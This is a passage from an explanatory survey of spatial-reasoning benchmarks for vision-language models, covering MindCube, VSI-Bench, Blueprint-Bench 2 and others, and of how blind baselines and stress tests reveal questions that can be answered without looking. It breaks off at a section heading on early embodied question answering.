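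That calculation doesn't work for two of the open models, whose combined scores look like mistakes. InternVL3-8B has 0.0% in the last column although it gave the correct size on 29.0% of the misleading views, and those answers should have counted on their own. The result for GPT-5.4 doesn't depend on those rows.

Attempts to fix this behaviour mostly reduced one kind of error but increased another. A prompt telling GPT-5-mini to first check whether the evidence was sufficient raised its abstentions on hidden answers from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Further training completely stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B from following appearances, but mainly because it then abstained on 86.2% of the misleading views. Giving models better visual evidence was more effective. On 209 of the misleading views, adding a map of estimated depths raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's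 correct answers from 25% to 33%, but also raised the share of answers that followed appearance. Adding a second photograph from a less misleading position raised correct answers from 25% to 51%.

In that last experiment, the researchers chose the second photograph. SpatialUncertain tests a single decision about the view and doesn't require models to move through a scene. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, so the percentages may already be out of date.

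### Looking again at the same picture

A question about a single image can also require more than one view of it. In ActiView, a model sees a coarse or cropped version of a photograph and then requests more views, and answering a question takes clues from 2.64 regions on average. GPT-4o enlarged about 69% of the regions that held a clue. Wang and colleagues also ran a freer version, in which a model could both zoom and shift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.0% on it, and 72.3% when given the clues that annotators had marked. Nearly all of its gap to the human score of 84.67% therefore came from how it used the evidence rather than from failing to find it.

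Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested repeated looking more directly. They considered earlier tests of basic vision, including CV-Bench, largely saturated. Their ActiveVision benchmark has 17 tasks in three families. Some tasks require a complete scan, such as counting the separate loops in a tangle of rope. Others require following a line, such as tracing a rope through its crossings and listing the labels along it. The rest require comparison, such as finding which shapes differ between two panels. Each picture contains more detail than a short description could capture, so a model cannot summarise it once and reason from the summary.

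A program first makes each picture as a line drawing with a known answer. An image generator then repaints it to look like a photograph, turning loops into ropes on driftwood or regions into fields seen from the air. Repainting could have changed some of the answers, but three people who took the whole test averaged 96.1%, so it can't have changed many. They took about half a minute per item.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of six leading models, each at its highest reasoning setting, solving 9 of the 85 items (10.6%). It got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three items (3.5%). With five items per task and such low scores, the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and people is too large to be chance. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the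 cost per item.

The models undercounted, by larger margins in crowded pictures. When comparing panels, they tended to answer that nothing differed. On the three tasks that involve listing things along a path, no model produced a fully correct list at any setting, and most lists contained an error within the first two entries.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues interpret these results as a lack of active observation, meaning that the models do not return to the image to form and test hypotheses. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models cannot locate fine detail accurately even on the first look. A model that gets the second entry in a list wrong has made a mistake before it needed to return to the image much. Despite its name, ActiveVision is also a passive benchmark, because the model receives the whole picture with the question. It tests attention to fixed evidence, not whether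 a model would look for missing evidence.

### When models write their own vision code

Zhang, Tao and colleagues then gave the same 85 items to coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs. Each worked alone with the picture and could crop, enlarge or process it in any way. Scores rose a good deal.

| System | Without tools | Writing its own code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
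| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Three people | 96.1% | not applicable |

The gains were mainly on tasks that reduce to a standard computation. To count copies of a shape, for example, an agent can cut out the template and compare each candidate with it. Following a line was harder. Of 25 such items, GPT-5.5 solved one, Opus 4.8 three and Fable 5 ten. No agent correctly counted the loops in any tangle.

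The agents repeatedly failed in two ways. First, code that works on clean drawings broke down on realistic textures. For example, cracks between cobblestones caused errors in a program meant to pick out the strands of a network. Second, the agents missed such errors when they looked at their own intermediate results. In one maze, the program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and found a route through it. The agent drew the route in red on the picture, inspected it, and reported that the path never crossed a hedge.

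## Several photographs and recorded video: MindCube and VSI-Bench

A second photograph can settle questions that one photograph leaves open, such as which of two paintings is larger. But each photograph is egocentric, so the model also has to work out where the second camera stood relative to the first before it can combine the two views.

### Fitting a few photographs together

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, built a benchmark called MindCube around that task. It has 21,154 multiple-choice questions about 976 groups of photographs, with at most four photographs to a question. In some groups (Rotation), the camera turns on the spot. In others (Around), it moves around objects that partly hide one another. In the rest (Among), which account for 86% of the questions, it circles a central object, so each photograph shows that object with something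 different behind it. Most questions are about things that can't be seen from the viewpoint in the question.

One item has four photographs of an object, taken from the front, left, back and right. The question is whether someone at the first viewpoint who turns right and walks forward would get closer to the window, which is visible in the second photograph. If the object is at (0, 0) and the front camera is at (0, −1) facing north, then the left camera is at (−1, 0) facing east, so the window behind the object in its photograph is on the east side. A person facing north who turns right faces east and walks towards the window, so the answer is yes. GPT-4o answered no because it treated the second photograph as taken from opposite the first, which puts the window on a different wall.

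In another item, GPT-4o had to say what was behind a person standing at the third viewpoint. It named the washing machine in the third photograph, which was behind the shoe in the middle of the scene but in front of the camera.

Five people averaged 94.55% on MindCube-Tiny, a subset of 1,050 questions. The best of the 17 models reached 47.62%, and guessing would score 32.35%. GPT-5 scored almost the same as the best model overall, but it answered 93.33% of the Rotation questions correctly and only 34.17% of the Among questions. Wang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with written descriptions. Even with detailed descriptions, one open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, fell from 47.08% to 35.92%.

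### Writing out a layout before answering

Psychologists call a person's map-like representation of where things are a cognitive map. In these tests, the term means a layout that a model writes out when asked, giving each object's position on a grid seen from above. Wang and colleagues tested whether writing one helps Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, before and after training it on 10,000 MindCube questions.

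| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 37.81% | 52.67% |
| Reasoned in words, then answered | 40.48% | 55.43% |
| Wrote a map, reasoned, then answered | 41.33% | 57.81% |
| The same, after further training by reinforcement learning | not tested | 61.33% |

Before training, adding a map to reasoning in words gave only about nine more correct answers in 1,050. Only 7.43% of the maps had all the objects in the right arrangement.

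Wang and colleagues then replaced the photographs with a correct map. The model scored 32.00% when it answered directly from the map, about the same as guessing. When it could reason first, it scored 41.43%, one more correct answer than it got with its own mostly wrong maps. The model evidently had trouble using a layout as well as building one, much as GPT-4 had trouble chaining StepGame relations that it could read correctly.

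Training improved the maps, but the model with more accurate maps did not always answer more questions correctly. A model trained to write a map and answer without reasoning got the arrangement right in 45.52% of cases and answered 54.29% of questions correctly. The model that also reasoned in words produced fewer correct maps (35.33%) but answered more questions correctly (57.81%).

Wang and colleagues also report a higher score, 70.67%, for a model trained on maps that always listed the objects in the same spatial order, such as clockwise. They suspect that a fixed order lets a model exploit the pattern without understanding the space, and they treat the results with shuffled lists as the main ones.

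### Training on MindCube in 2026

Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, used the 70.67% for comparison. They trained the same small model to build its map one photograph at a time, an approach inspired by homing pigeons, which navigate by landmarks such as highways. The model starts with the question, a written account of how the viewpoints relate and an empty map. It requests a photograph by number, adds what it sees to the map and repeats this until it decides to answer. It also writes claims about the layout as short lines of code, for example that object 1 is to the left of object 0 from view 4, and a program checks each line against the map. During reinforcement learning, the model gets no reward for a wrong final answer, and its reward for a right one is larger if it requested relevant photographs, drew the map correctly and wrote claims that passed the check.

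Deng and colleagues' trained model scored 80.5% on MindCube-Tiny, compared with 75.2% for the previous best method in their comparison. The whole gain came from Rotation, where the score rose from 55.5% to 85.0%, while the score on Among fell slightly. A model that had the same training but received all the photographs at once scored 34 points lower on Rotation, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence for active perception.

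That evidence is narrow. The model chooses what it sees only in the weak sense that applied to ActiView, because it picks from at most four photographs that somebody else took, and those photographs contain the answer. GPT-5 had also scored 93.33% on Rotation when given all the photographs at once, so a larger model didn't need to take them one at a time. Deng and colleagues also tested their model, without further training, on EmbodiedBench, where an agent has to move to objects in a simulated environment. It averaged 6.7%, against 6.3% for the untrained model. It did better on the basic instructions but dropped to zero on those that needed common sense or had complex wording, which they attributed to its weak grasp of language.

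Gains on MindCube don't necessarily extend to other sets of photographs either. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that the SenseNova-SI model family scores 85.7% on MindCube but 43.3% on MMSI-Bench. Six researchers in 3D vision wrote the 1,000 multiple-choice questions in MMSI-Bench by hand, each about a set of images. People score 97% on the benchmark, and GPT-5 scored 40%.

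*MMSI-Bench* (Yang et al., 2026) adds a written chain of reasoning for every question, which makes it possible to see where a model's own reasoning goes wrong. Yang et al. found four main kinds of error. Models misidentified objects, failed to match the overlapping parts of two views, failed to imagine the scene from another position, or made mistakes of logic. Progress since then has been slow. The system in *S-Agent* (2026), which gives a model spatial tools to call on, reached 46.4%, 1.2 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

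### Eight questions about a recorded walk-through

Video gives the model many more views, and neighbouring frames overlap. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VSI-Bench, which is built from 288 videos of real indoor spaces, including homes, offices and factories. The videos come from research collections that also contain labelled 3D scans of each space, so a program could compute most of the answers to the more than 5,000 questions. People wrote the route-planning questions.

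The table describes the eight tasks and gives scores for people, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Cambrian-S-7B. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model in 2024, and Cambrian-S-7B is a 2026 model trained for spatial questions. The human scores come from a subset of 400 questions, and their breakdown by task is from Wizwand's *Multi-view global spatial scene understanding on VSI-Bench Tiny* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) lists the model scores.

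| Task | What the model has to work out | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Cambrian-S-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many cabinets the room contains | 94.3 | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| Relative distance | Which of several objects is nearest to another | 94.7 | 51.3 | 71.1 |
| Relative direction | Where an object lies for someone standing at a second object and facing a third | 95.8 | 46.3 | 76.2 |
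| Route plan | Which turns lead from one place to another | 95.8 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Object size | How tall a stool is | 60.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| Room size | The floor area | 45.9 | 43.6 | 72.2 |
| Absolute distance | How many metres separate a keyboard and a TV | 47.0 | 30.9 | 50.5 |
| Appearance order | Which objects the video shows first | 100 | 34.6 | 80.1 |
| Average | | 79.2 | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Four of the tasks have options to choose from. The other four (object count, object size, room size and absolute distance) need a number, and an exact match would be too strict a test of an estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore score them by mean relative accuracy. For a true value y and an estimate ŷ,

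MRA is the fraction of the ten thresholds θ in {0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95} for which |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ.

Suppose two objects are 4.0 m apart and the model estimates 3.3 m. The relative error is 0.7 / 4.0 = 0.175. The estimate passes the seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, since the 0.80 threshold allows errors below 0.20, but it fails at 0.85, which allows only errors below 0.15. It therefore scores 0.7. An estimate of 4.7 m would also score 0.7, while one of 2.0 m would score 0. This partial credit suits a task in which nobody can be exact, but it also rewards a model for guessing a typical size without using the video, and regularities in VSI-Bench's answers make such guesses more likely to score.

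In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 45.4, GPT-4o averaged 34.0, and seven of the 12 open models scored below the chance baseline. By September 2026, SpatialSpeak reached 73.0 with a four-billion-parameter model, and two months later *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 72.3 with a larger one. Much of the rise comes from training data. SpatialSpeak scored 63.3 before its developers added three more sets of spatial training questions.

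The average understates the gap between models and people on most of the tasks. Cambrian-S-7B outscores people on all three measurement tasks, where people estimate poorly. On the other five tasks, people average 96 and Cambrian-S-7B averages 68. Route planning is perhaps the closest of the eight tasks to what a robot has to do, and scores on it rose by only about six points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Cambrian-S-7B.

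### Which frames the model gets

A model usually receives only a sample of a video's frames, chosen without regard to the question. *ReVSI* (2026) reports that under common sampling settings, many VSI-Bench questions become unanswerable or their stored answers become wrong. In one check of 565 counting questions, 95% were still answerable from the sampled frames, but the stored answer was correct for only 77%. If a room has six chairs and the frames show four, a model that correctly counts four loses marks. *ReVSI* also reports stored answers that were wrong because of noisy 3D scans.

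Models rank differently on the rebuilt benchmark, also called ReVSI. *S-Agent* reports the top score, 60.9, for Gemini 3 Pro, followed by 58.8 for its own system. The spatially specialized models in that comparison all score lower, although models of this type lead on VSI-Bench. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports 60.2 for a method that adds no spatial training, also ahead of the specialized models in its comparison. The comparisons are loose because the systems do not all receive the same frames, but they suggest that part of the progress on VSI-Bench comes from fitting that benchmark.

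### The map test on video

Yang and colleagues read Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanations for 163 wrong answers and attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning and the rest to perception or language. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a wall with a window. Gemini had to say which way someone coming from the door to the bed would turn to face the window. The correct answer was left, but Gemini answered "right", following the camera's movement instead of working out the layout of the room.

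"Thinking in Space", the paper that introduced VSI-Bench, asked Gemini to place the objects on a 10 × 10 grid to see what layout it had formed. A distance between two objects counted as correct if it was within one square of the true distance. Gemini got 64% of the distances right for neighbouring objects, and far fewer for objects further apart. It seems to have formed several small maps instead of one map of the whole space.

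They then had Gemini answer relative-distance questions with and without a map. It scored 46% without one, 56% after writing its own and 66% when given the true map. On a finer 20 × 20 grid, it scored 78% with the true map and 54% with its own. All these scores are even percentages, which suggests that the test had 50 questions, the number per task in the subset that people answered. If so, a ten-point gain is five more correct answers.

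Supplying the true map raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on VSI-Bench, whereas a supplied map lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on MindCube. Gemini is a much larger model and was presumably better at reading a map. Asking it to think step by step in words, without a map, lowered its VSI-Bench average by about four points.

### Drawing floor plans

Models have recently caught up with people on one task that requires combining information from many photographs. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent receives about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan. It works through 50 apartments in a row and keeps a notepad where it can record what it learns about typical layouts.

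Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. Andon Labs divides the number of connections that appear in both the real plan and the drawn one by the number that appear in either. For example, if a hall opens onto a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, and the living room is reached through the kitchen, the real plan has four connections. If the model draws the living room opening off the hall instead, three connections appear in both plans and five appear in either, so the connection score is 0.6. The other half comes from the number of doors in each room, how connected the plan is overall, the numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that random plans score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1.

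Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as humans. GPT-5.5, which was among the three best models when Andon Labs released the test in May 2026, scores 0.362. The human score covers only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate. The scoring accepts a mirror image of the true plan, so an agent that swapped left and right throughout would lose no points. Agents have to draw the rooms' relative sizes, but no part of the score measures size.

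### Finding the altered view

Models do much worse on another test that supplies several views of one place, from Princeton University and other institutions. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model four rendered views of a virtual room, one of them made after something in the room was changed. The model has to identify that view without being told what changed or given a view it knows is unaltered.

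In one item, a basketball appears in views B and D but not in A or C. View A is the odd one out because it shows the spot where the ball should be, and the spot is empty. View C doesn't include that part of the room, so it's consistent with B and D. A model that only checks which pictures contain a ball can't choose between A and C.

Across 1,000 such items, people scored 83.3%. The best of six models, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 39.7%, and the other five scored below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because views like C led them to the wrong answer. When Cao and colleagues counted only correct choices that came with a valid explanation, Astra Pro's score fell to 34.9%. Scores varied widely with the kind of change.

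| Change to the room | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Astra Pro, with a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 97.0% | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Object replaced or recoloured | 97.0% | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| Room mirrored | 95.0% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Object removed | 98.0% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Object moved | 71.6% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| Object rotated | 76.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |

Astra Pro comes close to people when the change affects which object is where. It does badly when the same object is in roughly the same place but has shifted or turned, because spotting that requires comparing distances and angles across viewpoints. Getting a floor plan's connections right doesn't require that precision, which may be why results on the two tests differ so much. Plain GPT-6 Astra reaches 85% of the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2, while Astra Pro reaches less than half of the human score here.

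Astra Pro scored 24% on 100 of the questions, and Cao and colleagues tried several ways to help it. Better prompts raised the score to 48% at most, and having GPT-6 Astra reconstruct the room in 3D raised it to 47%. Giving the model the exact position and direction of each camera, along with advice on how to compare views, raised it to 61%. On questions about moved objects, the model scored 20% with the advice alone and 70% with the camera data added. Much of the difficulty with moved objects therefore lay in working out where the cameras had been, which a robot that tracks its own movements would already roughly know. On questions about rotated objects, the model scored only 39% even with the camera data.

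Training also helps. Cao and colleagues trained a small open model on 700 items with explanations, and its score on questions about rooms it had not seen rose from 21.9% to 41.8%. They used only computer-generated rooms and did not test Gemini 4 Carbon.

### The search that somebody else has done

In all of these tests, other people had finished exploring the space before the model saw anything. The VSI-Bench videos come from people who were scanning rooms for 3D reconstruction, so they had reason to keep walking until the camera had covered the space. A model watching these videos never has to notice that it hasn't seen a corner of the room.

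For MindCube, Wang and colleagues kept photographs that faced along the main directions of the scene. They also rejected groups in which three or more photographs hid background objects that the others did not show. The model therefore never has to judge whether a view will be useful before moving to it.

Cao and colleagues also made sure there was enough evidence to answer each question by requiring the altered view and at least two others to show the changed part of the room clearly. Reviewers rejected items with more than one defensible answer. As in most single-image tests, "cannot tell" is never the right answer.

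While developing their test, Cao and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much the choice of views matters. In items with a distracting view, like the one that misses the basketball's spot, they replaced that view with a clear frontal one, which a person in the room could have walked round to get. They left the altered view and the other two unchanged. Astra Pro's score rose to 100% on removed and swapped objects, and from below 30% to above 60% on moved ones.

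OST-Bench (2025) comes a little closer to exploration by showing the model views in instalments and asking questions along the way. The model has to update its idea of the scene and answer from the views it has received so far, but its answers don't affect which views come next.

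## How much of a spatial benchmark can be answered without looking

*ReVSI* reports that answering "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench scores 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given the videos, scored 56%. The correct answer is "2" for 53% of the questions, and the rest of the score comes from partial credit, such as 0.4 for guessing 2 when the true count is 3. Always giving the most common answer also narrowly beats Gemini on absolute distance and relative direction.

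Researchers usually check for this problem with a blind baseline, the score a model gets from the question text alone, without the images or video. The check is at least a decade old. An early collection of questions about photographs came with question-only scores, and language researchers found that a program could often tell whether one sentence followed from another after reading only the second.

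### Knowledge and patterns

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that a blind baseline catches only part of the problem, because a model can answer without looking in two ways. It can use knowledge from its original training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or statistical regularities in the benchmark itself. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model is unlikely to know this in advance, but it could learn it from a few dozen examples.

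An ordinary blind baseline measures what a model already knows, so it mostly misses regularities that the model has had no chance to learn. A developer who trains the model on similar questions will teach it those regularities, perhaps unintentionally.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues measure those regularities by training a model on the test itself. For VSI-Bench, they randomly split the 5,130 questions into five equal parts. They briefly train Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the parts, then have it answer the questions in the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so that every question is answered by a model that did not train on it.

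Numerical answers get the benchmark's usual partial credit. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. The average over all questions is the Test-set Stress-Test score. Subtracting the model's zero-shot score, from before this training, gives an estimate of how much a model can learn from patterns in the text alone. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

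The table shows results for the two spatial benchmarks and three others. VideoMME has general questions about videos, MMMU has questions that need specialist knowledge, and MMStar has questions selected because they seemed to need the image. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, after training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
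| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The stress test and the ordinary blind baseline can give different results. Qwen2-7B scores 25.5 zero-shot on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, close to chance and to its score on MMStar, so the two benchmarks look equally safe by a blind baseline. But training adds 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar. MMMU shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the other questions barely improves its score, so GPT-4o's blind success probably comes from knowledge.

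Brown and colleagues also tried a random forest, a much simpler program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It scored 61.4 on VSI-Bench's object-size questions without video, while people who watched the videos scored 60.4 on a smaller sample. The forest relied almost entirely on the average size of each category of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. If a dishwasher is one standard deviation smaller than average, a guess of 90.4 cm is off by 3.9% and earns full marks. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so guessing the average for a light one standard deviation larger earns only 0.2 out of 1.

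The forest and the language model both learn from correct answers that a model taking the test never sees. Their scores therefore measure how much of a benchmark can be answered without looking, but they don't directly show whether any particular model answers that way.

### Ten thousand look-alike questions

To see whether a model could exploit patterns in VSI-Bench without access to the test, Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms from the same collections of 3D scans. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on these questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without the video rose by almost as much, 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7.

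Having the video raised the model's score by 10.8 points before training and 12.4 points after it, so training made the video only 1.6 points more useful. Most of the improvement is therefore not evidence that the model looks at the video, though a developer who saw only the scores with video might conclude that it had become much better at understanding rooms. The trained model may still use the video when it has one, since it could reach the same answers by looking.

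Cambrian-S, the spatially trained family from the previous section, has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A pre-release version scored 66.1 with the video and 46.9 without it, while five models that lacked this kind of training scored between 26 and 33 without the video. Still, adding the video raised Cambrian-S's score by 19.2 points, the largest gain among the seven models, so it seems to have learned something about using video too. VSI-Bench is also not unusually easy to answer without the video for models that have not trained on similar questions. *Cambrian-S* (2025), which introduced the family, found that visual input mattered much more on VSI-Bench than on VideoMME.

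### Removing the guessable questions

Brown and colleagues then wrote a filter for each type of question in VSI-Bench, based only on statistics of the answers. The size filter, for example, was based on how close an object's size was to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 questions (54%), and the team released the remaining 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased. The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions, before and after training on the 10,000 look-alike questions.

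| Test and model | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| VSI-Bench, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The handwritten filters lowered the trained model's score without video by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4, so the video helped it more than before. Having fewer questions does not explain this, because removing 54% of them at random left the gap between the two scores at 12.4 points on average. An automated method that repeatedly removed the most guessable questions and remeasured the rest widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the handwritten filters did.

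The filtered set still contains shortcuts. The trained model scores 32.0 on it without the video, 11.7 points more than before training. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the remaining questions, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns. Filtering also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. For these reasons, the researchers released the set as a separate test and not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

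Another limitation is how the questions were split. A random split lets a model train on some questions about a room and then answer others about the same room. Keeping all the questions about a room together reduced the language model's gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The random forest fell more, from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly on questions about the order in which objects appear.

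The results also depend on the diagnostic. The language model and the random forest flagged largely different questions for removal, and gains on CV-Bench ranged from 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark has no exploitable patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

Later papers sometimes treat the filtered set as cleaner than it is. *SpatialDuet* (Tran Thanh, 2026) says that a text-only model cannot answer the set's questions from non-visual patterns. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models lose only 6.3 points on the filtered set, scoring 56.4 and 57.0, and takes this as evidence of real spatial understanding. The small drop is encouraging but not conclusive, because another model scores 32.0 without video. The two models' scores on the same questions without video would be more informative.

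*ReVSI* also tries to balance the answers in its rebuilt benchmark. It adds counting questions whose answer is one, leaves out objects of nearly fixed size, such as toilets and beds, and replaces many short distances with longer ones. Always giving the most common answer now scores 52.2 on counting, down from 62.1 on VSI-Bench. Cambrian-S-7B falls much further, from 73.2 to 48.4, which is below the score for the constant answer. An October 2026 model described in *DK-VLM* (2026) scores 74.33 on VSI-Bench and 58.28 on the rebuilt test. These drops are not all due to shortcuts, because the rebuilt test also corrects wrong answers and adds harder questions.

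### Blank pictures and missing objects

A blind baseline can either withhold the images or show blank ones. On object-size questions in *ReVSI*, two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 65.0 and 65.3 with the real videos. When the researchers replaced every frame with black, InternVL3.5-8B still scored 50.3, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.7. So two models with nearly the same score can behave very differently without visual evidence.

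The prompt, though, told the models to answer from what the video showed, so a model that refused to guess was following instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.7 doesn't show that it measures a refrigerator when it sees one. It might recognize the refrigerator and recall the usual height.

The same researchers also removed only the frames that showed the object in question, leaving the rest of the room. The right answer to a counting question was then always zero, and people gave it every time. GPT-5.2 gave it 74% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62%. The six models with extra spatial training gave it at most 8.1% of the time, and Cambrian-S-7B gave it 1.1% of the time. These models apparently learned to assume that an object is present whenever a question asks about it.

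Removing the picture sometimes improves the score. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on where one object is relative to another from the camera's position, first with the pictures and then with a blank grey image in place of each one. Each question had two options, so chance was 50%. Without the pictures, accuracy on left and right fell from 82% to 49%, while accuracy on above and below stayed at 59% to 60%. This matches the earlier finding that models use the picture for left and right but not for up and down. On front and back, the model scored 31% with the picture and 45% without it. Liao and colleagues conclude that it interprets a real depth cue backwards.

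A single blind baseline averaged over all the questions would have hidden this reversal. Grey rectangles are unusual inputs and might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to missing evidence, so Liao and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs from other questions and got similar results.

Blind scores are also high on tests for self-driving cars. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ego3D-Bench, which has more than 8,600 questions about street scenes, each photographed by several cameras mounted on a car. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with the photographs and 53.8% without them. Chance is 37.5%, and people scored 85.3%. The models therefore kept about three-quarters of their advantage over chance without the photographs.

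Gholami and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, such as the size of familiar objects, but the wording of the remaining questions probably gives away some answers. Many specify that the front view faces north and name the view in which each object appears. If a question asks whether the car gets closer to a cyclist in the front view by moving two metres north, a model can work out without the photograph that the answer is almost certainly yes. This takes some spatial reasoning, but of the kind that StepGame tests, where the relations are already given in words.

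Blind scores are high outside spatial reasoning too. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on general visual benchmarks with and without the images. For every pair of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. Part of any blind score comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so this comparison understates how much the images help.

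### A clean test can still be passive

Shortcuts and passivity are separate faults. In the notation Y = M(Q, o), a question has a text shortcut if the model can get the answer from Q without using o. A benchmark is passive if the model did not choose o. VSI-Bench-Debiased has fewer text shortcuts than VSI-Bench, but its questions are still about recorded walk-throughs in which the model had no control over the camera.

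*KilometerVision* (2026) describes a passive benchmark built from videos of long walks through cities. It seems to have no text shortcuts, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than chance when given blank frames. One question asks whether the place at the end of the video appeared earlier in it, and if so when. A model that is unsure can't walk to the next corner and look for something familiar, as a person there could, because it has only the recording.

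A test that passes every blind check can still have shortcuts in its images. Two models did better than people at spotting repeated places in KilometerVision, apparently by matching frames that looked alike rather than tracking the route. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) reports a similar problem in VSI-Super, a test of memory for very long videos. A simple program that matches images to text did much of what the specialized systems could do, without combining anything into a layout. The Test-set Stress-Test cannot find these shortcuts because its diagnostic model is given no images.

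Active tests can have text shortcuts too. If a model has to explore a room to count the chairs, but the answer is usually "2", it can usually guess correctly without exploring. In early embodied question answering, where an agent moves through a building to find the answer, agents without visual input did well.

Shortcuts can distort scores more in an active test, because a model gains more from them when it explores poorly. Suppose the two models that scored 54% on the mug question now guess whenever they haven't found the objects, and the wording lets them guess correctly 45% of the time. The model that explores poorly but reasons well guesses in four rooms out of ten and scores 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 72%. The model that explores well but reasons poorly guesses in only one room out of ten and scores 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 58.5%. Researchers can detect these shortcuts by also scoring each model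 with a step budget of zero, so that it has to answer from the starting view.

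## Answering questions by moving through a building: OpenEQA

Text shortcuts were a problem in active tests from the start, and most early active tests used embodied question answering. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task with questions such as "What color is the car?" The agent has one forward-facing camera and no map, and it may be standing in a bedroom when it gets the question. It has to work out that cars are usually in garages, find the garage and look at the car.

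Das and colleagues used virtual houses that people had designed with an online interior-design tool. They automatically generated more than 5,000 questions from four templates. Two ask for an object's colour, one asks which room it is in, and one asks what is on, above, below or next to it. Only the last template concerns spatial relations between objects, and it produced about 2% of the training questions.

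To prevent guessing, Das and colleagues discarded questions with predictable answers, such as which room the refrigerator is in. They measured predictability by normalized entropy, which is 0 when the answer is always the same and 1 when all answers are equally common, and kept questions that scored at least 0.5, which is a lenient cut-off. If a question has two possible answers and one is right in 80% of houses, its entropy is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72, so it passes, even though a program that has learned the usual answer gets it right four times in five.

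### Programs that never looked

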